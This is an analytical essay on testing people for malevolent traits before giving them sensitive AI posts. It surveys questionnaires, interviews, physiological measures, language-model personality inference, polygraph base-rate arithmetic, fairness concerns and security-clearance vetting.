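The matched forced-choice sets cut the inflation by more than two-thirds. But the faked scores predicted outcomes expected to be linked to the trait no better in this format than in the others, and no better than they predicted outcomes with no expected link. A person who can't tell which option looks best still has to pick one, and may do so for reasons that have little to do with their personality. Everyone in this experiment faked, whereas some real applicants answer honestly, so real applicants' scores would be more informative.

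Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to malevolence, and people could not raise their agreeableness scores at all in the matched version. Wetzel and her co-authors suspect that this version measured agreeableness poorly to begin with, which makes the result less encouraging.

Pooled estimates of faking on forced-choice tests vary widely. In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, Cao and Drasgow (2019) found that scores rose by only 0.06 standard deviations on average when the stakes were high, but people inflated the traits most relevant to the job more than the others. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado (2021) found that scores for conscientiousness, which nearly every employer wants, rose by 0.49 standard deviations in the best type of forced-choice test and 1.27 in the worst. They also found less faking among real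 applicants than in experiments. According to *A New Investigation of Fake-Resistance of MFC Measure* (2021), tests that often mix positive and negative statements in one set may remain open to faking.

A more important weakness for measuring malevolence is that rankings show which of a person's traits are stronger than others, but don't directly show how strong any of them is. A mildly vain nurse and a murderous dictator could give identical answers, both ranking "I like to be admired" above "I hold grudges" and "I enjoy scaring people". A test for malevolence has to compare trait levels between people. Newer statistical models can recover some information about absolute levels, but Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) note in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* that the resulting scores are often unreliable and hard to compare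 between people.

### Integrity tests and interviews

Integrity tests cover dishonesty at work. Some include direct questions, such as whether the candidate has ever stolen from an employer or thinks that most employees do. Others resemble personality questionnaires and are designed to detect carelessness or hostility to rules. By 1984, at least 5,000 companies used honesty tests. Employers also gave about 1.7 million lie-detector tests in 1985. American law largely ended that practice in private companies in 1988.

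In 2012 Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies of integrity tests. The tests correlated at 0.42 with misconduct that employees admitted to, but at only 0.15 with misconduct from company records or other people's reports. The higher figure partly reflects employees' candour, because both the test answers and the admissions are self-reported. But company records miss a lot of misconduct, so the true correlation may lie between the two.

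In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. This makes interviewers more consistent, but a charming, well-prepared candidate can still invent a convincing story. The PCL-R is designed to catch such stories by checking the interview against records. A trained assessor talks to the person, often for more than an hour, reads court, prison, school or employment records, and uses both to score each of the 20 items. If a man describes a happy marriage and his records contain three restraining orders, the assessor can treat the lie itself as evidence.

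The score depends heavily on the person's file, and an executive rarely has one like a prisoner's. Even with good files, the typical error is about 3 points out of 40, so a person who scores 30 could have a true level of 25 or 35. Assessors can also be biased towards whoever is paying them. In a 2013 study, Murrie and colleagues hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they worked for the defence. An assessor hired by a company to check the founder's favourite candidate would face similar pressure.

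### Colleagues and past conduct

People who have worked under a candidate have seen things that the candidate will not volunteer. In a 360-degree review, superiors, colleagues and subordinates all rate the same person. Averaging their ratings cancels many individual quirks. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, one rater has a reliability of 0.3, but the average of eight has a reliability of about 0.77, which is (8 × 0.3) / (1 + 7 × 0.3). Averaging helps only if the raters' mistakes are independent, so if a charming manager has fooled all eight, their average rating will be wrong despite being very reliable.

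Ratings of dark traits by other people are less developed than self-ratings. *The Dark Informant-Rated Triad (DIRT)* presents evidence from two studies, one of 281 people and another of 395 pairs, for a short scale. According to *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* (2026), researchers have usually reworded self-report scales without showing that the new versions are valid.

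Raters can lie too. Some of the students in Walker and MacCann's experiment rated an imagined friend and could make the friend look better or worse almost at will. When they tried to make the friend look bad, some scores rose by as much as 3.70 standard deviations. A candidate therefore gains a lot by choosing friendly referees, as does a rival who fills in the form. Real colleagues may have less reason to distort their ratings, and they risk contradicting one another if they do.

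Clare Diane Harris, who co-wrote *What is malevolence?*, at first thought that 360-degree reviews were too easy to manipulate. Another contributor to the same discussion disagreed, arguing that psychopaths often struggle to stay undiscovered and have to keep changing jobs or social circles. Harris conceded that reviews could work on people who don't yet have much power, but she still worries about powerful people, because raters fear that the boss will guess who complained. She adds that narcissists tend to attract fervent followers, whose praise can outweigh other people's complaints. Anyone reading the reviews should therefore look at the spread of ratings as well as the average, because a manager with ten lukewarm ratings can have the same average as one with seven glowing ratings and three from frightened raters.

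A candidate can't improve records of past conduct on the day of the interview. Court judgments, regulators' findings and disciplinary decisions also describe what someone did, so an employer doesn't have to guess at a hidden trait. Security-clearance investigators rely heavily on such records. Harris considers careful background checks hard to game, but costly and liable to miss warning signs. The main weakness of records is that a patient person may leave none, and victims may have signed confidentiality agreements or been too afraid to complain.

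### Games, hidden tests and reaction times

Psychologists can put people in situations where kindness costs money. In the simplest such game, a player receives €10 and decides how much to give to a stranger. Games come closer than questionnaires to measuring the weight *w* that a person gives to someone else's well-being. If a player can pay €1 to destroy €3 of a stranger's money, doing so is worthwhile to the player only if *w* is below −1/3.

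A candidate for a well-paid job will share the €10 and destroy nothing, because this costs only a few euros and the purpose of the test is obvious. Games are therefore more useful for research on anonymous volunteers. Even there, one decision about a small sum is weak evidence of a person's character.

In a hidden test, people don't know they are being assessed. Some police forces run integrity tests in which, for instance, investigators plant a wallet full of cash for an officer to find. Harris regards well-designed tests of this kind as among the few manipulation-proof measures already in use. They take a lot of staff time, and they become less useful once people learn to expect them. They would also be better at catching petty thieves than ambitious schemers, because someone who hopes to control a company has a strong reason to hand in the wallet.

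Implicit tests are meant to measure attitudes that people don't report. In the implicit association test, a person sorts words as fast as possible by pressing two keys. Someone who links cruelty with pleasure should be quicker when "torture" and "fun" share a key. The differences are fractions of a second, and a person's scores on two occasions typically correlate at only about 0.5, so a candidate's result could change a lot within days. People can also alter their scores by deliberately slowing down, so Harris does not think the test is promising unless psychologists combine it with a bodily measure.

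### Startle, pupils and brain scans

Bodily measures are attractive because most people can't directly control their reflexes. Harris has listed several techniques for further research.

| Technique | What it records | Practical points |
|---|---|---|
| Startle reflex | How hard a person blinks at a sudden noise while looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures | Cheap and portable |
| Pupil measurement | How much the pupils widen in response to pictures or faces | Cheap and portable |
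| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp, to within milliseconds | Fairly cheap, but imprecise about where in the brain the activity is |
| Near-infrared spectroscopy | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | Portable, but can't reach deeper regions |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood flow throughout the brain | At least ten times as expensive as near-infrared spectroscopy, and slow |

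One of the clearest findings involves the startle reflex. Most people blink harder at a loud noise while looking at something unpleasant, such as a mutilated body. In 1993 Patrick, Bradley and Lang tested 54 imprisoned sex offenders. The non-psychopaths showed this pattern, but the psychopaths blinked less strongly during unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones. To pass such a test, a psychopath would have to produce a reaction rather than suppress one. Thinking hard about something frightening might help, though few people would manage it without practice.

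Pupil studies have included male prisoners with a history of serious sexual or violent offences, and children aged four to seven whose pupils widened less at unpleasant images. Researchers used the children's reactions to predict later conduct problems. But pupils widen with any kind of excitement, so a sadist who enjoys a picture of a person in pain might respond as strongly as someone horrified by it.

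These techniques measure fear, arousal or attention, and researchers have to infer callousness from the pattern. A soldier who has seen many mutilated bodies, or someone taking a sedative, may react as little as a psychopath. Harris acknowledges that many of the effects are quite small, so no single technique would be useful alone. She is even less hopeful about genetic scores and scans that show only the brain's structure. Studies that use costly scanners also tend to have few participants, which makes their results hard to reproduce. A scanner costs between $300,000 and $3 million, though that matters less for a post that a company fills once in ten years than for routine hiring.

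### Language models as judges of character

Language models might extract information from ordinary conversation that a questionnaire misses. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek on 555 interviews. Each model estimated the speakers' Big Five traits, and the researchers compared the estimates with the speakers' scores on a ten-item questionnaire. The models gave consistent estimates when asked twice, but the estimates correlated at no more than 0.27 with the questionnaire scores. The models also tended to place people at or above the middle of the scale. Longer transcripts and step-by-step reasoning made the spread of scores more realistic without making individual estimates more accurate.

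The correlations were low partly because the questionnaire has only two questions for each trait. If its reliability was 0.6, a perfect measure of the same traits would have raised the best correlation to about 0.35. Newer and larger models may also do better. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025) found that GPT-4o came closer to people's own scores when it first estimated their answers to each question and then calculated the traits from those answers. Still, even a model that matched the questionnaire perfectly would only predict what people say about themselves.

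Researchers have studied dark traits less than the Big Five. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists a 2024 attempt to identify narcissism from texts. If a model tends to avoid extreme scores, that would be a serious fault in a test for malevolence, where only the extremes matter. Models could also mistake an accent, a foreign speaker's bluntness or symptoms of depression for a personality trait.

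Candidates already adapt to an AI judge. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical when evaluated* (2026) describes an experiment in which people ranked four logical and four intuitive attributes that described them. They consistently put the logical ones at the top when they thought a machine would read the ranking, and gave a more balanced ranking when they thought a human would. Coaching would probably be easy too. A candidate could rehearse answers with a similar model a hundred times and keep the version it rated as kindest, whereas no human interviewer would tolerate so many attempts.

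AI may be better at noticing that someone is trying to impress. Vermilion (2026) used language models to score written answers to workplace scenarios for two kinds of self-presentation: trying to look capable and trying to look kind. The scores varied in sensible ways with the type of job and scenario. But nearly everyone tries to impress an employer, so a high score would not distinguish a malevolent candidate from a nervous one. Candidates can also get a chatbot to answer for them, and *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) studies how models distort their answers to dark triad questionnaires.

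### Judgements from a distance

Leaders seldom agree to take personality tests, so researchers sometimes infer their traits from speeches, biographies and public behaviour. In 2007 Chatterjee and Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer companies. They estimated narcissism from details such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, how often he said "I" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Companies whose leaders scored higher made more and larger acquisitions and had more extreme results, both good and bad.

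This method needs no cooperation, and the executives could hardly have been trying to beat it, because it had not yet been published. Now that it is known, a press officer could defeat it by choosing a smaller photograph. It also measures vanity much better than cruelty. Expert ratings of character cover more traits but are prone to hindsight bias, as with ratings of American presidents, and to political bias. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. Ratings from a distance can be useful for comparing many leaders but are a poor basis for judging any one of them.

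### The dispute between McAuliffe and Harris

William McAuliffe, a psychologist, wrote his doctoral research on how the wish to look good distorts measures of kind and antisocial traits. He initially thought that better behavioural tests and analysis of free text could help substantially, but he became much more pessimistic. His main objection is that measures that are harder to game are also much noisier, so easily gamed questionnaires tend to predict individual behaviour better despite their bias. He thinks a stronger signal would require something very invasive, such as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online. He also denies that the subject is neglected, because several branches of psychology study both malevolence and faking.

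Harris agrees with much of this and is even more pessimistic than McAuliffe about self-report in hiring, which she calls worse than useless. But she thinks questionnaires work well in anonymous research, where people have little reason to lie and the results can show which traits go with dangerous beliefs. She argues that manipulation-proof measurement is neglected, and that hardly any organisation uses it even for its most sensitive jobs. Since there are so few of these jobs, even expensive, slow tests could be worth having.

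McAuliffe seems right that psychology as a whole has not ignored the problem. The forced-choice research alone shows that, and Rico-Bordera's doctoral thesis lists a systematic review of two decades of objective and indirect tests for dark traits. Harris's narrower claim is also fairly well supported. There are large studies of faking on questionnaires, but the evidence for bodily measures comes largely from small studies of prisoners and children, few of which tested whether a motivated adult could cheat.

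McAuliffe and Harris's disagreement about questionnaires is partly about who fakes. Suppose people hide a fraction *k* of their malevolence, so that a candidate's score is (1 − *k*) times their true malevolence, plus noise. At *k* = 0.5, the questionnaire still puts candidates in roughly the right order, though less clearly. It becomes misleading only if *k* is above 1, because the most malevolent people then tend to look kinder than average. Skilled manipulators might well manage this, but ordinary applicants probably don't. So McAuliffe could be right about most candidates, and Harris about the few skilled manipulators, who matter most here.

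Harris's answer to the problem of noise is reasonable. She suggests combining several measures, which shrinks random errors but not a bias that affects all of them. In epilepsy, for example, EEG and fMRI together seem much more useful than either alone. Suppose each bodily test correlates at 0.3 with malevolence and the tests have nothing else in common. Four of them together would correlate with malevolence at about 0.53, and nine at about 0.69. But tests of startle, pupils and brain activity may all be affected by the same irrelevant things, such as low fearfulness or a bad night's sleep. If each pair of tests correlated at 0.3 for this reason, four together would correlate with malevolence at only about 0.44, and nine at about 0.49. Harris is unsure whether tests with independent errors exist.

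### A study that could settle it

Althaus and Baumann pointed out that the hardest part of validating any new test is finding suitable people already known to have malevolent traits. The obvious candidates are diagnosed psychopaths, but they differ from malevolent people who haven't been caught. Researchers still often use prisoners, and *Assessment of the Dark Triad in the Prison Population* (2026) reviews how reliable the scales are among them. A brain scan that distinguishes violent prisoners from students may be detecting impulsiveness, drug use or the effects of prison.

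Anonymous surveys offer a partial way round this and apply Harris's point about research. Researchers could invite people with very high scores to a laboratory and randomly divide them into two groups. One group would take a set of bodily and behavioural tests normally. The other would take the same tests after coaching, with a large bonus for scoring as kind. People with average scores would also take the tests, as a comparison group. If the coached group passed the questionnaires but still differed from the comparison group on the bodily tests, Harris would have a strong case for more investment. If the bodily tests could barely distinguish even the uncoached group from the comparison group, McAuliffe's pessimism would look justified.

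With 64 people in each group, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. If 3 per cent of volunteers scored high enough, researchers would have to survey about 4,300 people to find the 128 high scorers, assuming all of them agreed to come. This is affordable for a psychology study, since online panels of several thousand people are common in the field. The study would still miss anyone who conceals their traits even in an anonymous survey, and a bonus is a weaker motive than control of a company.

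A longer study could reach some of those people. Researchers would test several thousand people early in their careers, in fields such as AI, finance and government, and seal the results so that nobody could use them in hiring. Ten or twenty years later, they would compare the scores with court judgments, formal findings and confidential reports from former subordinates. By then, some participants who had seemed harmless at the start would have been exposed, and researchers could see how they had scored before they were detected. Very few would have reached great power. Of 5,000 participants, about 150 would be in the top 3 per cent for malevolence, and if one in twenty of those rose to a senior post, researchers would have seven or eight to study. Researchers would therefore have to use misconduct in mid-level jobs as a substitute.

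Even this design would make good tests look less accurate than they are. Some malevolent participants would never be caught, so correctly flagging them would be counted as an error. Reports from subordinates who had since left and no longer had anything to fear would correct some of this bias.

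## What screening achieves when tests make errors

Even a test that did well in such studies would misjudge some people. These errors do the most damage when few of the people tested have the trait, or when those who have it are the best at hiding it.

### One thousand candidates

Suppose 1,000 people apply for sensitive posts in AI, and 30 of them have the trait, meaning that they are more malevolent than the employers consider acceptable. This is a base rate of 3 per cent. The test has a sensitivity of 70 per cent, so it flags 21 of the 30 and misses 9. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it clears 873 of the other 970 and wrongly flags 97.

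Of the 118 people flagged, only 21, or about 18 per cent, have the trait. Harmless candidates outnumber malevolent ones by 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The 18 per cent seems surprisingly low because people easily confuse it with the chance that a malevolent candidate fails the test.

Of the 882 people the test clears, only 9 have the trait, or about 1 per cent. Hiring only from this group cuts the risk per post by two-thirds. If 50 engineers can each copy a model's weights, the chance that at least one has the trait falls from 78 per cent to about 40 per cent.

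Bayes' theorem gives the same results for any base rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, a flag multiplies the odds that a person has malevolent traits by 0.7/0.1, or 7. A clear result multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.3/0.9, or one-third.

Faking reduces the sensitivity. The table assumes that only malevolent candidates fake, so the test still wrongly flags 97 harmless people.

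| Sensitivity | Malevolent candidates flagged, of 30 | Share with the trait among those flagged | Share with the trait among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 9 | 8% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 3 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 1 or 2 | 1.5% | 3.2% |

At a sensitivity of 10 per cent, the test flags malevolent and harmless people equally often, so it is no better than drawing lots. At 5 per cent it is worse than no test, because it removes harmless people at twice the rate of malevolent ones. This happens only in the unlucky case where malevolent people fake their answers well and harmless people answer frankly. If harmless candidates also polished their answers, so that the test flagged only 4 per cent of them, a test with 5 per cent sensitivity would be almost useless but not harmful.

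A sensitivity of 70 per cent is an optimistic assumption even if nobody fakes the test. If malevolence and test scores follow bell curves, a test that correlates with malevolence at 0.5 and flags the same 118 people will catch about 14 of the 30 malevolent people, and 1.8 per cent of those it clears will be malevolent. Four bodily tests together might achieve a correlation of roughly 0.5 if their errors were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.3, the test would catch about 9.

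### Spies and polygraphs

The US government has long used polygraphs to screen employees for spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what such screening would achieve among 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen spy has a 90 per cent chance of producing a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee. Guessing would score 0.50. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be for someone to fail.

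| Threshold | Spies who fail, of 10 | Loyal employees who fail, of 9,990 | Share of spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 5% |

These figures are slightly off, but not by enough to affect the conclusion. The National Research Council assumes that the results of spies and loyal employees follow two bell curves with the same spread. An accuracy index of 0.90 then puts their averages about 1.81 standard deviations apart, and the suspicious threshold would flag about 1,656 loyal employees instead of 1,598. An appendix to the same study gives 208 false alarms for each spy caught, while the table implies 200.

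The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly. When a trait is this rare, the overall share of correct results is almost no guide to whether a test is useful.

The test in the example with 1,000 candidates also has an accuracy index of about 0.90. Among the 10,000 employees, it would flag 7 spies and 999 others, so fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged would be spies, whereas 18 per cent of the candidates flagged for malevolence would be malevolent. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. Screening for malevolence therefore looks more promising than screening for spies, but only if employers want to exclude everyone in the most malevolent 3 per cent. If they want to find the few people who would use AI to cause a catastrophe, the base rate could be as low as it is for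 spies, and most of the people they rejected would never have done anything terrible.

The National Research Council thinks the accuracy of real polygraph screening is below 0.90. All 57 studies behind its estimates concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file. Screening questions have to be vaguer, and an honest person may not know whether a careless remark years ago counts as revealing a secret. The Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. A test for malevolence has the same difficulty, because there is usually no particular event to ask about.

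Polygraph screening might still deter spying or prompt confessions. But these benefits depend on people believing the machine works, and the National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert one that people believe is real. Deterrence would probably do less against malevolence, because people can't decide to stop being callous the way they can decide not to sell secrets. At best, some malevolent people would not apply, but some nervous or private people would stay away too.

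### A cutoff or one piece of evidence

With a hard cutoff, an employer rejects everyone above a certain score, so a charming candidate can't persuade the interviewer to make an exception. But the cutoff is only as consistent as the scoring. In a mock-crime study that the National Research Council describes, six interpreters judged the same 30 polygraph charts. If all six had used the same cutoff on the rating scale, the most cautious would have accused 27 per cent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 per cent.

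With a hard cutoff, the employer also ignores everything else they know about a candidate. Suppose several former subordinates describe a candidate as vindictive, and the employer puts the chance that he has the trait at 20 per cent before testing him. If he fails the test with 70 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, that chance rises to about 64 per cent. If he passes, it falls to almost 8 per cent, still well above the average for untested candidates. For a candidate who fails but has no such complaints against him, the chance is only 18 per cent. The same result should therefore lead to different decisions about different people.

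An employer can also combine the test with a second check, such as a careful investigation of past conduct. Suppose the investigation catches 80 per cent of malevolent people and clears 90 per cent of the others, and its errors are independent of the test's.

| Rule | Malevolent candidates rejected, of 30 | Others rejected, of 970 | Share with the trait among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject anyone who fails the test | 21 | 97 | 1.0% |
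| Investigate those who fail, and reject only if the investigation agrees | 17 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Investigate everyone, and reject anyone who fails either check | 28 | 184 | 0.2% |

Investigating only the people who fail the test spares nearly nine-tenths of the harmless people whom the test alone would reject, and it requires 118 investigations instead of 1,000. The strictest rule makes sense only for a post where a mistake would be disastrous and good candidates are plentiful. In practice, the test and the investigation will often make related errors, since someone who charms colleagues for years may leave few complaints for investigators to find. Doctors similarly follow a mammogram with a biopsy, which works because the biopsy is more accurate. The Council knew of no comparable test to follow a polygraph.

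The Council advised agencies that use polygraphs to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, and the same rule seems right for tests of malevolence. But if the score is only one input among many, a manager who likes the candidate can explain it away. The Council asked several times for the Energy Department's manual on weighing polygraph results against other evidence but never received it, and found no written standards at any other agency. A reasonable compromise is for a bad score to trigger an investigation that the hiring manager can't waive, and for the final decision to depend on what the investigators find.

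Passing a test can also create false confidence. Security officials told the Council's committee that they regarded people who had passed a polygraph as cleared of suspicion. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for years, and the Council thinks he would probably have passed three polygraphs during that time without trying to cheat. Suppose a company tests its staff and then supervises them less. If the test cuts the share of malevolent staff from 3 per cent to 1, the company is still safer unless the average malevolent employee becomes three times as likely to succeed in doing harm. If faking means the share falls only to 2.3 per cent, an increase of less than a third in that likelihood would wipe out the benefit.

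### Testing at hiring or before promotion

A wrongly rejected applicant usually loses one job offer, and the employer can hire somebody else. Mistakes about existing staff do more harm. According to the National Research Council, an agency that sidelines a loyal employee loses skills learned on the job and has to train a replacement, and colleagues may become demoralised. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers concerned could do little work for years. This difference is a reason to test people before hiring them.

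Testing before promotion has other advantages. There are fewer people to test, and colleagues have had years to observe them. The base rate may also be higher, because people with malevolent traits seem to want power more. If 7.5 per cent of candidates for the top posts have the trait, about 36 per cent of those flagged by the test in the example would have it, twice the share among flagged ordinary applicants. However, about 2.6 per cent of the candidates it clears would still have the trait, nearly the same share as among untested ordinary applicants.

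A company can also reduce the harm from screening mistakes by refusing only the promotion. A researcher who fails the screening can then keep her job, salary and colleagues but not gain sole control of a training run. This is better than suspending her during an investigation, though she may still resent the refusal, and resentment is a risk in someone with access to model weights.

An early test can't detect how twenty years of power may later change someone, so it can't replace checks before promotion. Regular tests on known dates give people time to prepare, and the Council thinks tests at unpredictable times would probably work better. Screening at hiring and promotion doesn't cover founders who appointed themselves.

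### Where the trade is worth making

Let *L* be the average harm from appointing a person with the trait, and *C* the cost of rejecting a good candidate, including what that candidate would have achieved. Rejecting everyone whom the test flags prevents 21 bad appointments at the price of 97 good ones, assuming there are enough posts for all of them. It is worthwhile if

21 × *L* > 97 × *C*

or if *L* is more than about 4.6 times *C*. If faking cuts sensitivity to 30 per cent, *L* must be about 11 times *C*. For the polygraph at its suspicious threshold, the ratio is 200.

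*L* is an average, and many of the people it covers would do little harm. If one in 200 malevolent appointees caused a catastrophe and the rest did no harm, the catastrophe would have to be more than about 920 times as bad as losing a good candidate for screening to be worthwhile. It probably wouldn't be that bad if the appointee were an ordinary programmer, but it easily could be if they were able to copy a dangerous model or decide what goals it is trained to pursue. The National Research Council regards the damage from an undetected spy as the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were junior employees who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets, but a successful spy can cause enormous harm.

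*C* also varies. Rejecting a nuclear physicist does more harm than rejecting a baggage screener, because the employer will struggle to find another physicist and the physicist will struggle to find another suitable job. If an AI company has six good candidates for finance director, wrongly rejecting one does it little harm. If only one researcher knows how to find secret loyalties in a model, rejecting her could be more dangerous than hiring her. Some of the people a company rejects will join its rivals, so screening by a single company may only move the danger elsewhere.

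Screening is easiest to justify for the few posts whose holders can do great harm alone and are fairly easy to replace. Chief executives meet the first condition, but the people best at faking a test are likely to be among them. For engineers with access to model weights, requiring two people to approve every copy may help more than a test. If 3 per cent of engineers have the trait and the pairs are random, the chance that both approvers have it is about 0.09 per cent, though one might deceive or bully the other.

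The US Energy Department eventually became more selective in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department's polygraph programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it doesn't make the result more reliable for anyone who still has to take the test. The Council accused an earlier commission on FBI security of missing this distinction.

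### Fairness to the people who fail

Althaus and Baumann raise the objection that a test for malevolence discriminates against people for traits they did not choose and can't change. They reply that employers already select for intelligence, which people don't choose either. This is a good reply, since nobody has a right to control a powerful AI system, and an airline may refuse to employ a pilot with poor eyesight. But 97 of the 118 people flagged in the example don't have the trait, and penalizing them is the more serious unfairness.

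The mistakes may also be more common for some groups. The Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph in ways that resemble lying. A malevolence test could have similar faults. Employers can check for this by comparing error rates between groups, but they need many test results and a reliable way to tell who was harmless. Being able to challenge the evidence would help individuals more, and a record of conduct is easier to challenge than a brain scan.

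Another objection is that screening punishes people before they have done anything wrong. Refusing someone a post is not punishment in the usual sense, and governments refuse security clearances to people who have committed no crime. The objection is much stronger if a company tells other employers that someone failed, or if the result becomes public, because one uncertain score could then end a career. Althaus and Baumann also mention the worry that testing for malevolence could make personality tests common in ordinary jobs, where a malevolent person could do too little harm to justify the tests' errors. Both problems are reasons to limit tests to a few posts, keep the results confidential and let people take the test again.

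Screening might also remove useful people. Althaus and Baumann accept that some narcissism and Machiavellianism may help entrepreneurs and politicians in certain situations, and that different roles suit different personalities. They would therefore exclude only the most extreme people. An accurate test would spare people who are merely bold, but a noisy test with a strict cutoff will still reject many of them.

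Losing dissenters would be worse than losing other harmless candidates. Someone who interrupts a meeting to say that a model is unsafe may score as hostile on a questionnaire and get bad reviews from annoyed superiors. If 50 of the 970 harmless candidates are habitual dissenters, and the test flags 30 per cent of them instead of 10, it will reject 15 of them instead of 5. Screening could therefore leave a company with fewer people willing to oppose a malevolent leader. To reduce this risk, researchers could give the test to people with a known history of justified dissent and drop any question that they fail unusually often.

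### Who controls the test

The Soviet Union is the clearest warning about political misuse. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its authorities sent many dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. Psychiatrists often diagnosed them with "sluggish schizophrenia", a category that Andrei Snezhnevsky and his colleagues in Moscow had developed. The diagnosis did not require hallucinations, and it could apply to people who seemed normal to everyone who knew them. Its supposed symptoms included "reformist delusions".

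Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general, campaigned for the right of the Crimean Tatars to return to their homeland. In 1969 a commission of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where other psychiatrists declared him mentally ill. The authorities could choose which opinion to act on, and they confined him until 1974. Semyon Gluzman, a psychiatrist, helped to write an assessment that disputed the diagnosis, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. After Grigorenko left the country, American psychiatrists examined him and found no mental illness.

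The theory of malevolence holds that the most dangerous people may seem kind and calm. But anyone who treats kindness as a possible disguise can dismiss almost all evidence in an accused person's favour. Assessors should therefore require positive evidence of cruelty or exploitation before judging someone malevolent, and should never count the lack of it against them.

One reply to the fear of misuse is that the Soviet authorities didn't need an accurate test, so refusing to develop one would not have protected Grigorenko. A trustworthy test might even help people a government falsely accuses. But Althaus and Baumann hope that a test could win enough public trust to stop a future dictator, and that trust would also make a false result more damaging to an honest opponent. A government can also abuse a sound test by choosing who has to take it.

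A less extreme example comes from the Pentagon. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported in September 2026 that investigators were looking for people who had leaked information to journalists. *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, 2026) describes the tests as a sign of how far the Defense Department will go to stop unauthorised disclosures. A polygraph can't distinguish a leak that endangers lives from one that exposes wrongdoing. It is also unlikely to identify the right person. If one of the 50 had leaked, and the polygraph was as accurate as in the Council's calculation at the suspicious threshold, about eight innocent people would fail. Brian O'Neill, who worked at the CIA for 27 years, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) about the certainty that such tests can seem to offer.

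The chief executive of an AI company could misuse a malevolence test in much the same way, by ordering it for employees who had complained to a regulator while exempting friends. A sensible precaution is to give control of the test to people the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss, and to make the chief executive take it too. In a dictatorship, where the ruler can appoint or dismiss anyone, a test is more likely to protect the ruler than to stop him.

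## Vetting people for sensitive posts, and how it would work in AI

Governments and financial regulators routinely refuse people sensitive posts without testing them for malevolence. Officials look at what a candidate has done, question people who know them and keep checking after the appointment. These schemes were set up to prevent spying, nuclear accidents and bank failures, so officials consider cruelty only incidentally. An AI company could still use much of the same procedure.

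| Scheme | Main grounds for refusal | Who decides | Appeal | Checks after appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | Disloyalty, foreign ties, debt, drugs, crime, dishonesty | An official at a government agency | A written reply, then a review panel | Automated record checks and a duty to report problems |
| US Human Reliability Program (nuclear materials) | Breaking rules, drink or drugs, conditions that impair judgement | The senior federal manager of the site | A hearing before an administrative judge, then an under secretary | A full review every year |
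| UK Senior Managers Regime (banks) | Dishonesty, incompetence, money troubles | The bank first, then the regulators | The regulators' own review, then an independent tribunal | A yearly review by the bank |

### Security clearances

The US government requires a clearance for almost anyone who needs to see classified information, including the staff of private contractors. The Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) apply the same standards to "sensitive positions", whose holders could seriously damage national security even without access to classified information. An engineer who can copy the weights of a leading AI model would fit that description well if she worked for the government.

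A candidate first fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records. Althaus and Baumann point out that for a top-secret clearance, investigators also interview colleagues, friends, neighbours and former spouses, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results under 13 headings. Three concern loyalty and foreign ties. The others are sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Requirements Issued* (2017), the list had not changed since 1995.

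The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again, so few of these headings work as a simple cut-off. Debts from a medical emergency count less against a person than debts from gambling. Lying to investigators is normally enough for refusal, but an adjudicator may not refuse someone only because of a polygraph chart or because they have had counselling. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must refuse the person.

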